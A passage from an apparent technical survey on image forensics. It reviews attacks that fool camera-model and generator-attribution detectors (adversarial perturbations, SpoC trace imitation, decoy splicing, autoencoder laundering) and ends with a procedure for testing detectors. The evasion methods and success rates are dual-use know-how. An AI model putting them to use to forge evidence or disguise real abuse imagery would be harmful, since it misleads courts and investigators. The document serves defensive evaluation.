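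An anomaly in the corner of the generated images caused the false matches, which all disappeared when Klier and Baier cropped the images and fingerprints to a central square of 512 by 512 pixels. Cropping is an easy precaution, and they confirmed that generated images still match their own generator's fingerprint afterwards, but they did not check this for photographs. A phone photograph carries a much weaker sensor pattern and may lose too much of it, so a laboratory should check this before cropping every picture.

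### Changing the answer of a learned camera detector

Learned detectors usually identify the camera model, because phones of the same model process pictures in a similar way. An attacker can fool such a detector without copying anything from a camera. In *A Counter-Forensic Method for CNN-Based Camera Model Identification*, Güera, Bestagini and colleagues (2018) trained a network to recognise ten camera models from patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The network classified 97.7% of test patches correctly. They then attacked the correctly classified patches.

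An FGSM attack, designed only to cause a wrong answer, fooled the network on 93.1% of the patches with changes too small to see. The network was on average 95.3% confident in its wrong answers. A second attack, designed to make the network name a particular camera model, succeeded on more than 99% of the patches for every target model. But it pushed individual pixels to their minimum or maximum values, and the changes were usually visible. The patches came from plain scenes such as cloudy skies, which make these changes easier to spot.

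Güera and colleagues say their method needs only the network's predictions, but both attacks calculate gradients through the network, so the method is white-box unless the attacker uses a surrogate. They also changed patches held in memory as fractional values, and did not report how many of the altered patches would still succeed after JPEG compression. Later researchers found that white-box attacks of this kind on camera model detectors failed on compressed images.

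#### SpoC

Cozzolino, Thies and colleagues (2019), in *SpoC*, imitated the camera's traces instead, and used synthetic images as the starting point. Like the trace-rewriting networks for evasion, SpoC trains a network to alter an image's traces, but it aims for those of one chosen camera model. Two other networks guide the training:

- A discriminator learns to tell real photographs from the chosen model apart from synthetic images, both before and after SpoC has altered them. To fool it, the altering network has to add camera traces and remove the generator's.
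- An embedder, trained on pictures from 600 camera models, turns an image into a list of numbers that is similar for all pictures from one model. The altering network has to bring its images close to the list for the chosen model.

Another loss term penalises changes to the image's content. The attacker needs a few hundred photographs from the chosen camera model, but doesn't need access to the detector or its outputs.

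Cozzolino and colleagues tested SpoC against four camera model detectors that were not used in its training. Each detector chose among ten models, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. They altered 10,000 synthetic images to imitate each of five models and saved them as JPEGs. The detectors attributed 55.6%, 64.7%, 73.4% and 69.3% of the images to the imitated model. PGD attacks built on the other three detectors, which changed the images about as visibly, succeeded on 0.5–20%. SpoC succeeded on 48–74% of images from two generators that were not used in its training.

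SpoC was most successful against the most accurate detector and least successful against the least accurate one. This fits the idea that SpoC really imitates the camera's traces, since a detector that recognises those traces better should also recognise them better in a good copy. However, four detectors are too few to be sure.

The altered images also fooled detectors of synthetic images, although Cozzolino and colleagues did not retrain SpoC for this. The table shows the true positive rates of five detectors, first on images from the five GANs in their training data and then on images from two other GANs.

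| Detector | Known GANs, before | Known GANs, after | Unseen GANs, before | Unseen GANs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 99.9% | 44.3% | 82.1% | 1.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.4% | 45.7% | 80.6% | 5.2% |
| FFD | 97.8% | 27.2% | 75.9% | 4.7% |
| PatchForensics | 78.9% | 3.7% | 22.8% | 0.1% |
| Spec | 76.1% | 8.5% | 22.0% | 1.0% |

Between 45% and 74% of the images from the two unseen GANs, depending on the pair, fooled both a camera model detector and a synthetic-image detector, so an analyst who ran both on one of these images would have got consistent but wrong results.

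The synthetic-image detectors learned what real photographs look like from 4,000 pictures from ten camera models, apparently the same pictures that SpoC was trained to imitate. This favoured the attacker, and detectors trained on other cameras might have resisted better. SpoC changed pixels by about 7 grey levels on average (root mean square), roughly ten times as much as a copied sensor fingerprint does. All of its test images came from GANs. *ISPCloak* (Zhao, Wan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to newer AI-generated content by adding realistic camera noise.

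SpoC imitates a camera model but doesn't copy the sensor fingerprint (PRNU) of any individual phone. An analyst with the phone that supposedly took the image could still find that its fingerprint is missing.

### Planting evidence of an edit

Camera traces also help analysts find edits, because a pasted region often comes from a different camera. In *Adversarial mimicry attacks against image splicing forensics*, Boato, De Natale and colleagues (2024) attacked two detectors that locate edits this way. Noiseprint extracts the camera model's characteristic noise pattern, and EXIF-SC estimates whether different patches come from photographs with the same camera settings. Both then look for a region that does not match the rest.

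The attack hides the real edit and creates a decoy, an unedited region that the detector should mark as edited. The attacker needs to know the network that turns patches into features, but not the later steps that turn features into a map. They choose one set of target features for patches that should look untouched and another for patches in the decoy, then use gradients to change each patch so that its features move towards its target.

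Boato and colleagues tested the attack on 280 spliced images from the Columbia and DSO-1 collections. The table gives the pixel-level AUC, which measures how well the detector's scores separate pixels inside a region from those outside it.

| Detector and images | Real edit, no attack | Real edit, attack on this detector | Real edit, attack on the other | Decoy, no attack | Decoy, attack on this detector | Decoy, attack on the other |
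|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXIF-SC, DSO-1 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| EXIF-SC, Columbia | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Noiseprint, DSO-1 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Noiseprint, Columbia | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The decoy worked better than the concealment, since the real edit still stood out slightly. But lowering the threshold enough to mark most of the real edit would also have marked at least half of the untouched background.

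An attack on one detector had little effect on the other, so comparing their maps would often have exposed the attack. An attacker who knows about both detectors can attack them in turn, and doing so created the decoy in both maps. But the second attack sometimes partly undid the first, and Noiseprint then recovered some of its ability to find the real edit.

Boato and colleagues tested only images that contained a real edit. They did not report results for decoys in untouched photographs, which an attacker would use to discredit a genuine picture. That attack should be easier, because there is no real edit to hide.

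### What the errors mean in court

A copied sensor fingerprint can lead to a false accusation. The false match rate of 10⁻⁵ does not protect the accused, because it covers only chance matches between unrelated cameras, not planted fingerprints. To answer the accusation with a triangle test, the accused needs their phone, or photographs the forger could not have obtained, along with the old pictures they once posted. Someone who has sold the phone and deleted the pictures may have no defence, even if the copy was crude. Traces of a camera model are weaker evidence against one person, since thousands of people own the same model, but they can make other planted evidence more believable.

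If an attacker hides an edit or a generator's trace, a party who knows that the picture is false can't prove it, and the forensic report may even support the forger. A decoy can also destroy proof, because the court may set aside a genuine photograph or suspect the photographer of tampering with it.

A guilty owner can also claim that someone copied the camera's fingerprint and planted it in the image. The triangle test can help the prosecution answer this claim. If the owner has posted only 20 photographs and the test finds no trace of any of them in the disputed image, the fingerprint is unlikely to have been copied from those photographs, because the test identified about 95% of the stolen photographs even after the improved attack. The same result is much weaker evidence if the owner has posted hundreds.

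Cameras that attach a cryptographic signature to each picture do not rely on statistical traces. But Park, Vilesov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chimera* that an attacker can use such a camera to photograph a fake on a screen and get a genuine signature. The attack then only has to fool a recaptured-image detector and a deepfake detector at the same time.

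## Making an image carry a generator's trace

An attacker can copy a generator's trace, like a camera's, to mislead generator attribution, which usually picks an image's source from a list of candidates. *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?* (2018) applied the averaging method of camera forensics to several GANs and found a distinct pattern for each. *Attributing Fake Images to GANs* (2018) instead trained a classifier, which could distinguish even GANs that differed only in their random training seed.

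Attribution is now accurate when nobody is trying to defeat it. The method in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026) identified the correct generator for 98.9% of images in a collection with 25 generators and 95.0% in one with 27. It also withstands the processing that images usually undergo online, but that processing isn't designed to fool it.

### Removal and forgery

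Yao and Juarez (2026), in *Smudged Fingerprints*, define two goals for an attacker. Let F(x) be the generator that an attribution method names for image x, let y be the generator that really made it, and let yₜ be an innocent generator of the attacker's choice. The attacker looks for an altered image x′ that meets one of these conditions:

removal: F(x′) ≠ y, with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

forgery: F(x′) = yₜ, where yₜ ≠ y, with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

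As in evasion, d is the distance between the two images and ε is the perturbation budget. Removal protects someone who used, say, a banned generator. Forgery shifts the blame to a company whose system didn't make the image. If the method must pick a generator from a fixed list, a successful removal also attributes the image to the wrong generator, but the attacker doesn't choose which one, and the method's confidence is usually low.

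Forgery is harder than removal because the attacker needs one particular wrong answer. Suppose that a method scores an image from generator A at 2.0 for A, 1.5 for B and −1.0 for C, and names the generator with the highest score. To remove A's trace, the attacker only has to close the gap of 0.5 between A and B, so that the method names B. To make it name C, they have to close a gap of 3.0 and keep C ahead of B as well. With 12 candidates, any of 11 wrong answers counts as removal, but only one counts as forgery. With two candidates, the goals are the same.

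An attacker with access to the attribution method can use its gradient to raise an image's score for the target generator. Without that access, they need sample images from the target generator, and if it is commercial, a subscription may be enough to get them. Blurring or recompressing an image can damage the trace it already carries but can't add the trace of a chosen generator.

An image that is no longer attributed to generator A may still look synthetic, so a real-versus-synthetic detector may still catch it.

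### Early removal attacks

Wesselkamp, Rieck and colleagues (2022), in *Misleading Deep-Fake Detection with GAN Fingerprints*, removed traces from GAN images without access to the detector. They compared four methods that work on the frequency spectrum. The first discarded the highest frequencies. The second subtracted the average difference between the spectra of generated and real images, and the third suppressed only the peaks in that difference. The fourth used a regression model to find the frequencies that best separated generated from real images.

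They altered 1,000 images from each of four GANs, trained on faces and on bedrooms, and adjusted each attack to distort the images by the same average amount, about 8 grey levels root mean square. Discarding the high frequencies led a CNN classifier to label 90–100% of the images natural. Subtracting the average difference almost never fooled that CNN, but on 74–100% of images it fooled a detector that compares an image's spectrum with a GAN's average spectrum. The two detectors evidently relied on different parts of the same fingerprint, so an attacker who doesn't know which detector is in use can't be sure which part to remove.

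These success rates should be discounted somewhat, because the spectrum-comparing detector was only 56–98% accurate before the attack and an ordinary blur fooled the CNN on every face image. Wesselkamp and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the detector classified the image as natural. Their CNN could identify which of the four GANs had made an image, but they did not try to make it attribute an image to the wrong one.

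Later removal attacks are stronger. In *Untraceable DeepFakes via Traceable Fingerprint Elimination*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network only on real photographs, without access to any attribution model. The network fooled six such models on an average of 97.08% of images, and retraining one of them on the altered images did not help.

### Fourteen attribution methods under attack

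Yao and Juarez were the first to test removal and forgery side by side across many attribution methods. They used 12 generators: six GANs, three diffusion models and three variational autoencoders. All 12 were trained on the same face photographs, so an attribution method couldn't tell them apart by subject. Yao and Juarez trained 14 attribution methods on 1,000 images from each generator.

Each method has an extractor φ, which turns an image into a list of measurements, and a classifier h, which turns the measurements into a name, so F(x) = h(φ(x)). The study gives the attacker three levels of knowledge:

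- **White-box.** The attacker has both φ and h and runs PGD through them. If φ has no usable gradient, the attacker replaces it with a smooth approximation or trains a network to imitate it.
- **Black-box with the candidate list.** The attacker knows which generators the method can name, collects images from all of them, trains a surrogate classifier and hopes that the attack transfers.
- **Black-box without the list.** The attacker can only apply light noise, blur, JPEG compression or resizing. Yao and Juarez tested these edits for removal alone.

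At every level, the attacker can request images from the generators but cannot see inside them. The strongest attackers have full knowledge of the attribution method. A March 2026 University of Edinburgh statement about the study incorrectly describes them as having full knowledge of an image generator.

The attacks could change each pixel value by up to about 6 grey levels, and the altered images looked unchanged. Yao and Juarez attacked only images that the method had already attributed correctly, so comparisons between methods must also consider each method's accuracy. The table gives percentages, sorted by accuracy. Where several white-box attacks were possible, it shows the most successful one, and the "simple edit" column shows the most damaging of the four edits.

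| What the method measures | Accuracy, no attack | Removal, white-box | Removal, surrogate | Removal, simple edit | Forgery, white-box | Forgery, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features learned by a ResNet-50 | 98 | 100 | 78 | 49 | 100 | 6 |
| Statistics of JPEG-style frequency patterns | 95 | 100 | 93 | 81 | 99 | 14 |
| Co-occurring values within colour channels | 91 | 98 | 85 | 51 | 52 | 11 |
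| Frequency features learned by F3Net | 90 | 91 | 82 | 76 | 18 | 13 |
| Distance from real images, learned features | 88 | 84 | 56 | 35 | 10 | 7 |
| Co-occurring values across colour channels | 87 | 85 | 85 | 42 | 12 | 10 |
| Distance from real images, frequencies | 84 | 31 | 71 | 69 | 3 | 7 |
| Strength of each frequency band | 81 | 100 | 99 | 94 | 58 | 18 |
| Rate at which high frequencies fade | 79 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 26 | 26 |
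| Noise left after denoising | 67 | 100 | 10 | 14 | 98 | 0.5 |
| Distance from real images, pixels | 64 | 91 | 2 | 1 | 16 | 0 |
| Repetition in the noise | 40 | 100 | 35 | 25 | 100 | 4 |
| Spectrum of the noise by radius and angle | 27 | 77 | 15 | 32 | 9 | 3 |
| Share of over- or under-exposed pixels | 24 | 59 | 13 | 13 | 10 | 2 |

White-box removal succeeded more than 80% of the time against 11 of the 14 methods, and removal using a surrogate model succeeded more than half of the time against nine. For six methods, a single light edit removed the attribution from more than half of the images.

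White-box forgery succeeded on 98–100% of images for four methods, including the most accurate one, and on 52% and 58% for two others. For the remaining eight, it succeeded on at most 26% of images.

Forgery with a surrogate succeeded on 8.6% of images on average. An attack that moved every image from its true class to one of the other 11 at random would hit the chosen target 9.1% of the time. So an attacker without access to the attribution method could usually make it name the wrong generator, but had little control over which one. The risk to a company is greater when the forger can download the method that investigators use.

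Some of the reported success rates are misleading. Yao and Juarez tried six PGD step sizes on each image and counted a success if any of them worked. A white-box attacker can check which one works, but an attacker with only a surrogate can't, so the surrogate rates are too high for someone who gets a single attempt. For the method that measures distance from real images in frequencies, the white-box removal rate of 31% is too low. The surrogate attack, which needs less knowledge, reached 71%, and an attacker with full access could use it too, so the real white-box rate is at least 71%. The white-box attack probably did worse because the network that imitated the method's extractor was a poor copy.

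Attribution based on the noise left after denoising was hard to manipulate without access to the attribution method. Surrogate attacks removed the attribution of 10% of images and forged it for 0.5%. With access, removal and forgery almost always worked, so the method's robustness depended on secrecy. Even without an attack, it attributed only two images in three correctly.

#### Why some generators are easier to frame

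The table doesn't show differences between targets, because the researchers drew each forgery target at random. In the results for individual generators, traces that were harder to remove tended to be easier to forge, and vice versa. Traces of diffusion models and VAEs were mostly easier to forge, while those of GANs were mostly easier to remove.

Yao and Juarez offer a possible explanation based on how a classifier divides up the space of possible images, though it is an intuition they did not test. If a generator's region is small and far from the others, a short step in almost any direction takes an image out of it, but moving an outside image into it is hard.

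The pattern also changes with the attribution method. The diffusion model ADM was unusually easy to forge under the two methods that count co-occurring values, but not under the others. A company that wants to know how easily it could be framed therefore needs a test with the method its accusers would use. The University of Edinburgh statement warns that forgery could shift blame onto legitimate companies. It says half of the 12 generators are vulnerable, but gives no cut-off for "vulnerable".

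All the images were faces of 256 by 256 pixels. The study did not cover larger candidate lists, chains of edits, or whether an analyst could find traces of the attack.

### Real photographs that look generated

Someone can also give a genuine photograph a generator's trace by passing it through the autoencoder of a latent diffusion model. The output looks almost identical but carries the decoder's trace, even though the model generated none of the scene. Forensic researchers call this laundering.

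Adding a generator's trace to an image can fool many detectors because they respond to the effects of the autoencoder rather than to invented content. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* attributed 97% of the change in the frequency spectrum of inpainted photographs' backgrounds to the pass through the autoencoder.

Mandelli, Bestagini and Tubaro (2024), in *When Synthetic Traces Hide Real Content*, laundered about 1,000 photographs of faces with four versions of Stable Diffusion. A CNN trained to tell real faces from generated ones, without any laundered images in its training data, labelled the large majority of the copies synthetic.

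The false alarm rate on such copies depends on the detector's training data and on which features it uses. Pandey trained small classifiers on features from the foundation model DINOv3. Classifiers trained on generated images flagged only 15–25% of the autoencoder copies of real photographs. Classifiers trained on such copies, labelled as fakes, flagged 50% when they used the foundation model's final layer and 98% when they used its middle layers. Training on copies lets developers build a detector without collecting fakes from every generator, but the detector will flag laundered photographs by design. Calling these photographs "fake" is correct in the narrow sense that the pixels came out of a generator's decoder, but "this image has passed through an autoencoder" would be a more accurate verdict.

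#### Who gains

The most obvious beneficiary is someone incriminated by a genuine photograph, because a forensic report that calls the photograph AI-generated would support their denial. Mandelli and colleagues worry about a worse case, in which someone launders real images of child sexual abuse so that they look AI-generated. Moderators or investigators may then treat the images with less urgency, although the child is real and may still be in danger. In both cases, the attacker needs no access to the detector.

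Laundering also makes it harder to identify the camera model that took a photograph. Mandelli and colleagues tested a camera identification network on photographs from 28 camera models. It identified the right model for 96.15% of the originals, but for only 39–57% of the laundered copies, depending on the version of Stable Diffusion. Guessing among 28 models would be right less than 4% of the time, although the paper compares the figures near 50% to a random guess. Laundering therefore weakens the traces of the camera model without erasing them. The remaining traces might give an investigator a lead, but not evidence strong enough to accuse anyone. If the original file turns up, it should still have its camera traces, and comparing it with the copy would expose the laundering.

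#### A detector for laundered photographs

Mandelli and colleagues also built a two-stage defence. The first detector separates real images from everything that came out of a generator's decoder. The second separates the flagged images into laundered photographs and fully generated images, which is possible because their spectra differ. Laundered photographs have nearly the spectrum of a real photograph, plus some peaks from the autoencoder's resampling, whereas the spectrum of most fully generated images is more spread out.

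On photographs that were not in the training data, the first stage caught every laundered copy and wrongly flagged 5.74% of the real faces. The second stage correctly identified 94.8% of the laundered copies and misclassified 2.9% of the fully generated images as laundered. It was trained only on images that had passed through a decoder, so it's unclear how it would classify the real photographs that the first stage wrongly flags.

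JPEG compression had little effect, but resizing caused errors. When Mandelli and colleagues halved the size of the images, the second stage recognised only 62.2% of the laundered copies, so it would have reported more than a third of these real photographs as fully generated. Its AUC was still 0.970, so a different threshold would have recovered most of the loss. But an operator often can't tell how much a platform has shrunk a picture, and so can't choose the right threshold. Doubling the size made the second stage class 14% of fully generated images as laundered, which wrongly implies that a real photograph once existed.

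The laundered test images came from the same four versions of Stable Diffusion as those in the training data. Pandey found that the trace belongs to the exact decoder, so there is reason to doubt that the results would hold for others. Mandelli and colleagues also left out perturbations aimed at either detector and images that a generator has partly altered, which lie between a laundered photograph and a fully generated image.

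### Attribution with a secret key

Yao and Juarez responded to the weakness of public attribution methods with *SPRINT*, which keeps the detector's task itself secret. For each candidate generator, the analyst uses a secret key to choose 32 of the 196,608 colour values in an image of 256 by 256 pixels. The analyst then trains a network on that generator's images to predict those 32 values from the image as a whole. Each network learns the regularities of its own generator and predicts less well on images from others. For generator j, the error on image x is

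eⱼ(x) = average of (predicted value − actual value)² over the secret positions of j

The analyst attributes the image to the generator with the smallest error. An attacker without the key can build the same kind of detector, but it will predict different values, so a perturbation that fools the attacker's detector has little effect on the analyst's.

On the 12 generators from *Smudged Fingerprints*, this method was 99.17% accurate. An attacker who knew everything except the key succeeded at removal on 0.54% of images and at forgery on 0.10%, with a budget twice as large as in the earlier study. Attacks with a surrogate classifier, and light noise, blur, compression and resizing, each succeeded on less than 1.3% of images. The ResNet-50 method was nearly as accurate, but the white-box attack succeeded at removal on all of its images and at forgery on more than 99%. SPRINT also reached 98.83%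 accuracy on six closely related versions of the GAN StyleGAN2, which differed only in the amount and treatment of their training data.

Hiding part of an ordinary method works much less well. Yao and Juarez hid from the attacker 31 of the 63 statistics in the method based on JPEG-style frequency patterns. Forgery success fell from nearly 100% to 15%, but surrogate attacks still removed the trace from 92% of images, and the method's accuracy dropped from 94% to 77%.

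The secret can partly leak without much harm. Removal succeeded on 1.2% of images when the attacker knew 8 of the 32 positions, 16.4% with 16, and 68.9% with all 32. The corresponding forgery rates were 0.2%, 3.2% and 36.9%. Even with all 32 positions, the attacker had to train their own networks on them. An attacker who also stole the analyst's trained networks would probably do better.

The attacker in these experiments never queried the real detector, so it's unknown how much they could learn from a deployed service that names a generator for every upload. All of the images were of faces. The compression test used JPEG quality 95, which is gentler than what Facebook, X or Telegram applied to the uploads described in the first section. Yao and Juarez leave stronger processing to future work.

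A company that faces a false accusation would mostly want to check the claim that an image came from its own generator. SPRINT can do this by accepting the claim only if the error for that generator is below a threshold. On the six StyleGAN2 versions, a threshold that accepted 95% of genuine images wrongly accepted 2.2% of images from the other versions. But Yao and Juarez tested this mode only against substituted generators, not against images altered to pass the check.

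Keeping the key secret also creates a problem in a dispute, because the accused company can't examine the detector without learning the key. In principle, another analyst could choose a new key, train new networks and repeat the test. A perturbation that happened to fool networks trained with one key should rarely fool those trained with another.

### Family traces that survive a second autoencoder

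If an autoencoder can make a photograph look generated, it might also make one generator's image look like another's. Chen and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with the method from the first section, which compares the average fingerprint of a set of images with those of known generators.

Most sets from SDXL, FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 kept their attribution after a pass through another family's autoencoder. When Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 images went through each other's autoencoder, only 3 of 24 sets from version 1.5 and 1 of 24 from version 2.1 kept theirs. A photograph has no generator trace of its own, so after laundering a detector can find only the decoder's trace. Images from the newer generators already have a strong trace, and another autoencoder seems to leave most of it in place. Laundering is therefore a poor way to blame another family for an SDXL image, at least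 against this method, although it may work for the older Stable Diffusion versions.

Each of these sets contained 16 images. With a single image, the method is much weaker even without an attack, as the first section described. It also assumes that all the images in a set come from one generator. In sets of eight, two images from elsewhere raised the rate at which it mistook a known generator for an unknown one from a target of 5% to about 26%. Someone who can add images to the evidence might therefore disrupt the attribution without altering the other images.

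Misattribution also happens without any attack. Many people fine-tune public generators on their own images. Chen and colleagues found that lightly modified versions usually kept the original model's fingerprint, and their method correctly attributed 551 of 576 image sets. For versions trained heavily towards a particular style, such as anime, it identified the original model in 1 of 360 sets. It also attributed most sets from three relatives of FLUX.1 to other models. When SDXL produced images at 512 pixels, the method attributed none of the sets correctly. Adding fingerprints made at the smaller sizes largely solved this problem for FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5.

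Chen and colleagues tested ordinary processing, such as compression, blur and sharpening, but not perturbations optimised to fool the method. Averaging over a set would not cancel a perturbation that shifts every image in the same direction.

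## Testing a detector and comparing published results

Published figures rarely show an operator how often a particular detector will be wrong on their own images when somebody is trying to fool it. To find out, the operator needs a series of tests. The order matters, because a failure in an early test can make the later ones pointless:

1. Write down the threat model.
2. Fix the threshold on clean data.
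3. Measure how often the detector fails without any attack.
4. Run attacks aimed at this detector.
5. Repeat the tests after compression and resizing.
6. Audit the training data and search for backdoors.
7. Test impersonation in both directions.
8. Report what nobody tested.

### The threat model and the threshold

The answers to the four questions in the second section define most of the threat model. The tester must also choose a perturbation budget and the number of attempts the attacker gets. A newspaper that checks readers' pictures with a public web service should assume that a forger has already tried many versions on the same service. A laboratory with an in-house detector can reasonably assume a single attempt.

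To set the threshold, Pandey scores n real photographs not used in training, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and takes the score at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), where ε is the false alarm rate the operator will accept. With 999 photographs and ε = 5%, that is the 950th score. New photographs from the same source will then exceed the threshold at most 5% of the time on average. With ε = 0.1%, the threshold is the highest score, so it depends on a single photograph. An operator who needs a rate that low has to collect far more than 999 photographs.

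The chosen false alarm rate can change which detector looks better. On GenImage, a collection of fakes from eight generators, Pandey compared a detector trained only on photographs and their autoencoder copies with SimLBR, which learned from 162,000 generated images. Pandey's detector caught 87.5% of the fakes and SimLBR 85.3% at a 5% false alarm rate, but at 1% the figures were 73.1% and 74.2%. These gaps are small, but the rate mattered more for AEROBLADE, which fell from 57% to 25% on a subset of the images. The tester should therefore choose a rate that suits the job before seeing any results, and keep the threshold fixed. Setting a new threshold for each attack would assume that the operator knows which attack is under way.

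### Failure without an attack

A forger may evade a detector without attacking it by using a generator it wasn't trained on. Cao and Gong trained a separate detector for each of the four ways of faking faces in FaceForensics++. Face2Face and NeuralTextures change a person's expression, while DeepFakes and FaceSwap replace the face. The table gives each detector's true positive rate on all four kinds of fake.

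| Trained on | Face2Face fakes | NeuralTextures fakes | DeepFakes fakes | FaceSwap fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face2Face | 98% | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| NeuralTextures | 7% | 90% | 1% | 24% |
| DeepFakes | 2% | 5% | 99% | 0% |
| FaceSwap | 2% | 1% | 2% | 98% |

The detectors caught 90–99% of fakes made with the methods they had trained on and 0–24% of the others. When tested on a mix of real examples and unfamiliar fakes, they labeled almost everything real, so their accuracy was 51–61%, close to chance. False alarms stayed at 1–3%, so an operator who monitored only the false alarm rate would not have noticed the missed fakes. Training on more methods did not help, and a detector trained on the other three methods caught 2% of the FaceSwap fakes.

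Newer detectors, including the foundation-model classifiers described in the first section, generalise better. But *RAID*, which presents a test set of attacked images, found that older published detectors still fail on newer fakes. The ResNet-50 detector that Carlini and Farid attacked had an AUC of 0.46 on unattacked images from four text-to-image models. Retraining it on images of the same kind raised its AUC to 0.99. An attack success rate for the published version on these images would be meaningless, because that version did no better than chance even without an attack.

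A tester should therefore keep whole generators out of the training data, not just some images from each, and report the result for the worst generator as well as the average. Pandey's detector caught 64.2% of fakes from its worst GenImage generator and SimLBR caught 45.0%, although their averages were close, at 87.5% and 85.3%.

The test should also cover the whole system, including the step that finds faces. Cao and Gong added random noise to video frames, and at one noise level the face-finding program Dlib failed to find a face in 62% of the frames from Facebook's collection but only about 10% of those from FaceForensics++. They suspect that the makers of FaceForensics++ chose videos whose faces were easy to find. A tester who counts only the faces that reach the classifier will leave these failures out of the results.

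### Benchmarks that mislead

Chameleon, the set of convincing fakes that Mavali and colleagues used, also contains real images for comparison. Pandey found that all 14,863 real images are 500 pixels wide, but only one of the 11,170 fakes is. Labeling every image of any other width as fake therefore catches 99.99% of the fakes with no false alarms.

The detectors Pandey tested made little use of this shortcut because they shrink or crop every image to a fixed square. Pandey measured the effect with two altered versions of the benchmark. One gave every fake the dimensions of a randomly chosen real image. The other applied the same amount of resizing and the same JPEG compression but kept each fake's shape. SimLBR caught 84.0% of the original fakes, 78.2% after the processing alone, and 75.8% once the dimensions also matched, so most of the loss came from the extra resizing and compression.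 A detector that used an image's original dimensions could have gained much more from the shortcut.

A tester can quickly check for this kind of flaw by training a simple classifier on file properties alone, such as width, height, format and compression settings. If the classifier separates real images from fakes, a detector might be relying on the same properties.

The method used to remove a shortcut can change which detector catches more fakes. Synthbuster pairs each fake with a photograph of a similar scene, but the photographs are much larger, which gives detectors a shortcut. Pandey matched the photographs to the size of the fakes in two ways, shrinking them in one test and cropping them in another. With shrunken photographs, Pandey's detector caught 4.4 points more fakes than SimLBR. With cropped ones it caught 9.7 points fewer, although the fakes and the detectors were the same. Neither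 method is neutral, since shrinking alters the fine detail that detectors use and cropping keeps only a small piece of the scene. A sensible tester would use the method closer to how the operator's photographs are processed, or report results for both.

Benchmark photographs also tend to be cleaner than the ones people send in. At a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, AEROBLADE flagged 48% of the GenImage photographs that Pandey had slightly blurred. A version of Pandey's detector that compares each image with its autoencoder copy flagged 4.0%, because its training set included blurred photographs labelled "real". When trained without those photographs, it caught 8.6 percentage points more fakes but flagged 39.9% of the blurred photographs. Anyone comparing the two versions by true positive rate alone would have picked the second, which raised too many false alarms on blurred photographs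 for most operators to use.

### A ready-made transfer test

Building an attack takes time and skill, so it makes sense to test a detector on existing attacks first. *RAID* contains 216,000 attacked images, made from 4,800 photographs and 19,200 fakes using three methods, each at budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. Each attack targeted seven surrogate detectors at once, three based on ResNet-50, three on CLIP and one on ConvNeXt. Running another detector on the images takes less than an hour.

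The team tested five recent detectors that were not among the surrogates. At a budget of 16/255, OmniAID's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.15 and DDA's from 0.93 to 0.34. The other three ended between 0.56 and 0.67. In a small test on 50 fakes, the commercial service Sightengine detected 66% before the attack and none after.

Failing this test is strong evidence that a detector is not robust, if it did well on the unattacked originals. Passing is much weaker evidence of robustness, because the attack was not designed for the detector under test and its success depends on how closely that detector resembles the surrogates. RAID describes the test as necessary but not sufficient. In its experiments with one surrogate at a time, attacks built on CLIP detectors worked well against other CLIP detectors but had almost no effect on two of the ResNet-50 detectors.

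None of the seven surrogates in RAID's attack uses DINOv2, and two classifiers built on DINOv2 were among those whose AUC fell least, from 0.85 to 0.73 and 0.75 at a budget of 16/255. These classifiers could be more resistant, but an attacker who downloads DINOv2 would probably do much better than RAID's attack, since Musso and colleagues fooled a DINOv2 detector far more often once they knew its backbone.

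The attack may not have caused the mild losses. Random noise of the same maximum size reduced the seven surrogates' AUC by 9.8–15.9% of its starting value across the budgets, compared with 64.8–86.8% for the attack. Under attack, the two DINOv2 classifiers lost 12.6% and 14.7%, which is within the range for noise. The published noise test did not include them, so a tester should run the same control on the detector in question.

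A detector that passes the test could still have other weaknesses. The images are 256-pixel crops in a lossless format, and the team did not design the perturbations to survive processing. The fakes come from four generators, the newest of which is SDXL. The images are public, so a developer can train on them, which would make a good score hard to interpret. The test doesn't cover poisoning, or images made to carry the trace of a chosen camera or generator.

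### An attack built for the detector

A detector that passes still has to be tested against an attack designed for it. The tester usually has access to the model even if the expected attacker does not, and can use a white-box attack to measure how much the detector's robustness depends on keeping the model secret. The attack should target the complete system, including any cropping, cleaning step or second classifier, because an attacker who knows about these parts will account for them.

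The main danger is that a weak attack makes the detector look strong. In the RAID trials, with a budget of 8/255, the same ten-step attack reduced AUC by 64.8% with the best step size and by 40.1% with the worst one tried. Against detectors left out of the surrogate set, a method designed for transfer reduced AUC by 85.7% on average at that budget, compared with 70.6% for ordinary PGD.

If an attack's success rate stays well below 100% even with a very large budget, the attack is flawed, because an attacker who can change every pixel freely could replace the image with a real photograph. If an attack through a surrogate does better than one with full access, the full-access attack needs work, as happened with one of the attribution methods that Yao and Juarez tested. The tester should also attack fakes and real photographs separately, because a combined score can't show whether the operator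 will face missed fakes or false alarms.

### Compression and resizing

The next step is to repeat these tests on images processed as they would be before reaching the detector. The tester needs results for four sets: originals, processed originals, attacked images, and processed attacked images. Without the processed originals, the tester cannot tell how much of a loss in performance the processing would have caused even with no attack.

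In RAID's processing test, JPEG compression at quality 75 weakened the attack on the three CLIP detectors at 16/255, reducing the loss of AUC from 86.5–97.6% to 45.2–67.2%. The loss hardly changed for the other four detectors. But RAID compared the compressed, attacked images with uncompressed originals, so some of the remaining loss may come from the compression itself.

Reporting results with both the original threshold and one reset on processed photographs is also useful. The original threshold shows the performance an operator will get, and the reset one shows whether the evidence is still there. When Pandey enlarged images by half, one detector lost 24.5 points of true positive rate even with a reset threshold, so the enlargement had damaged the trace itself. Shrinking the images to three quarters of their size reduced the rate by only 2.7 points.

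### The training data

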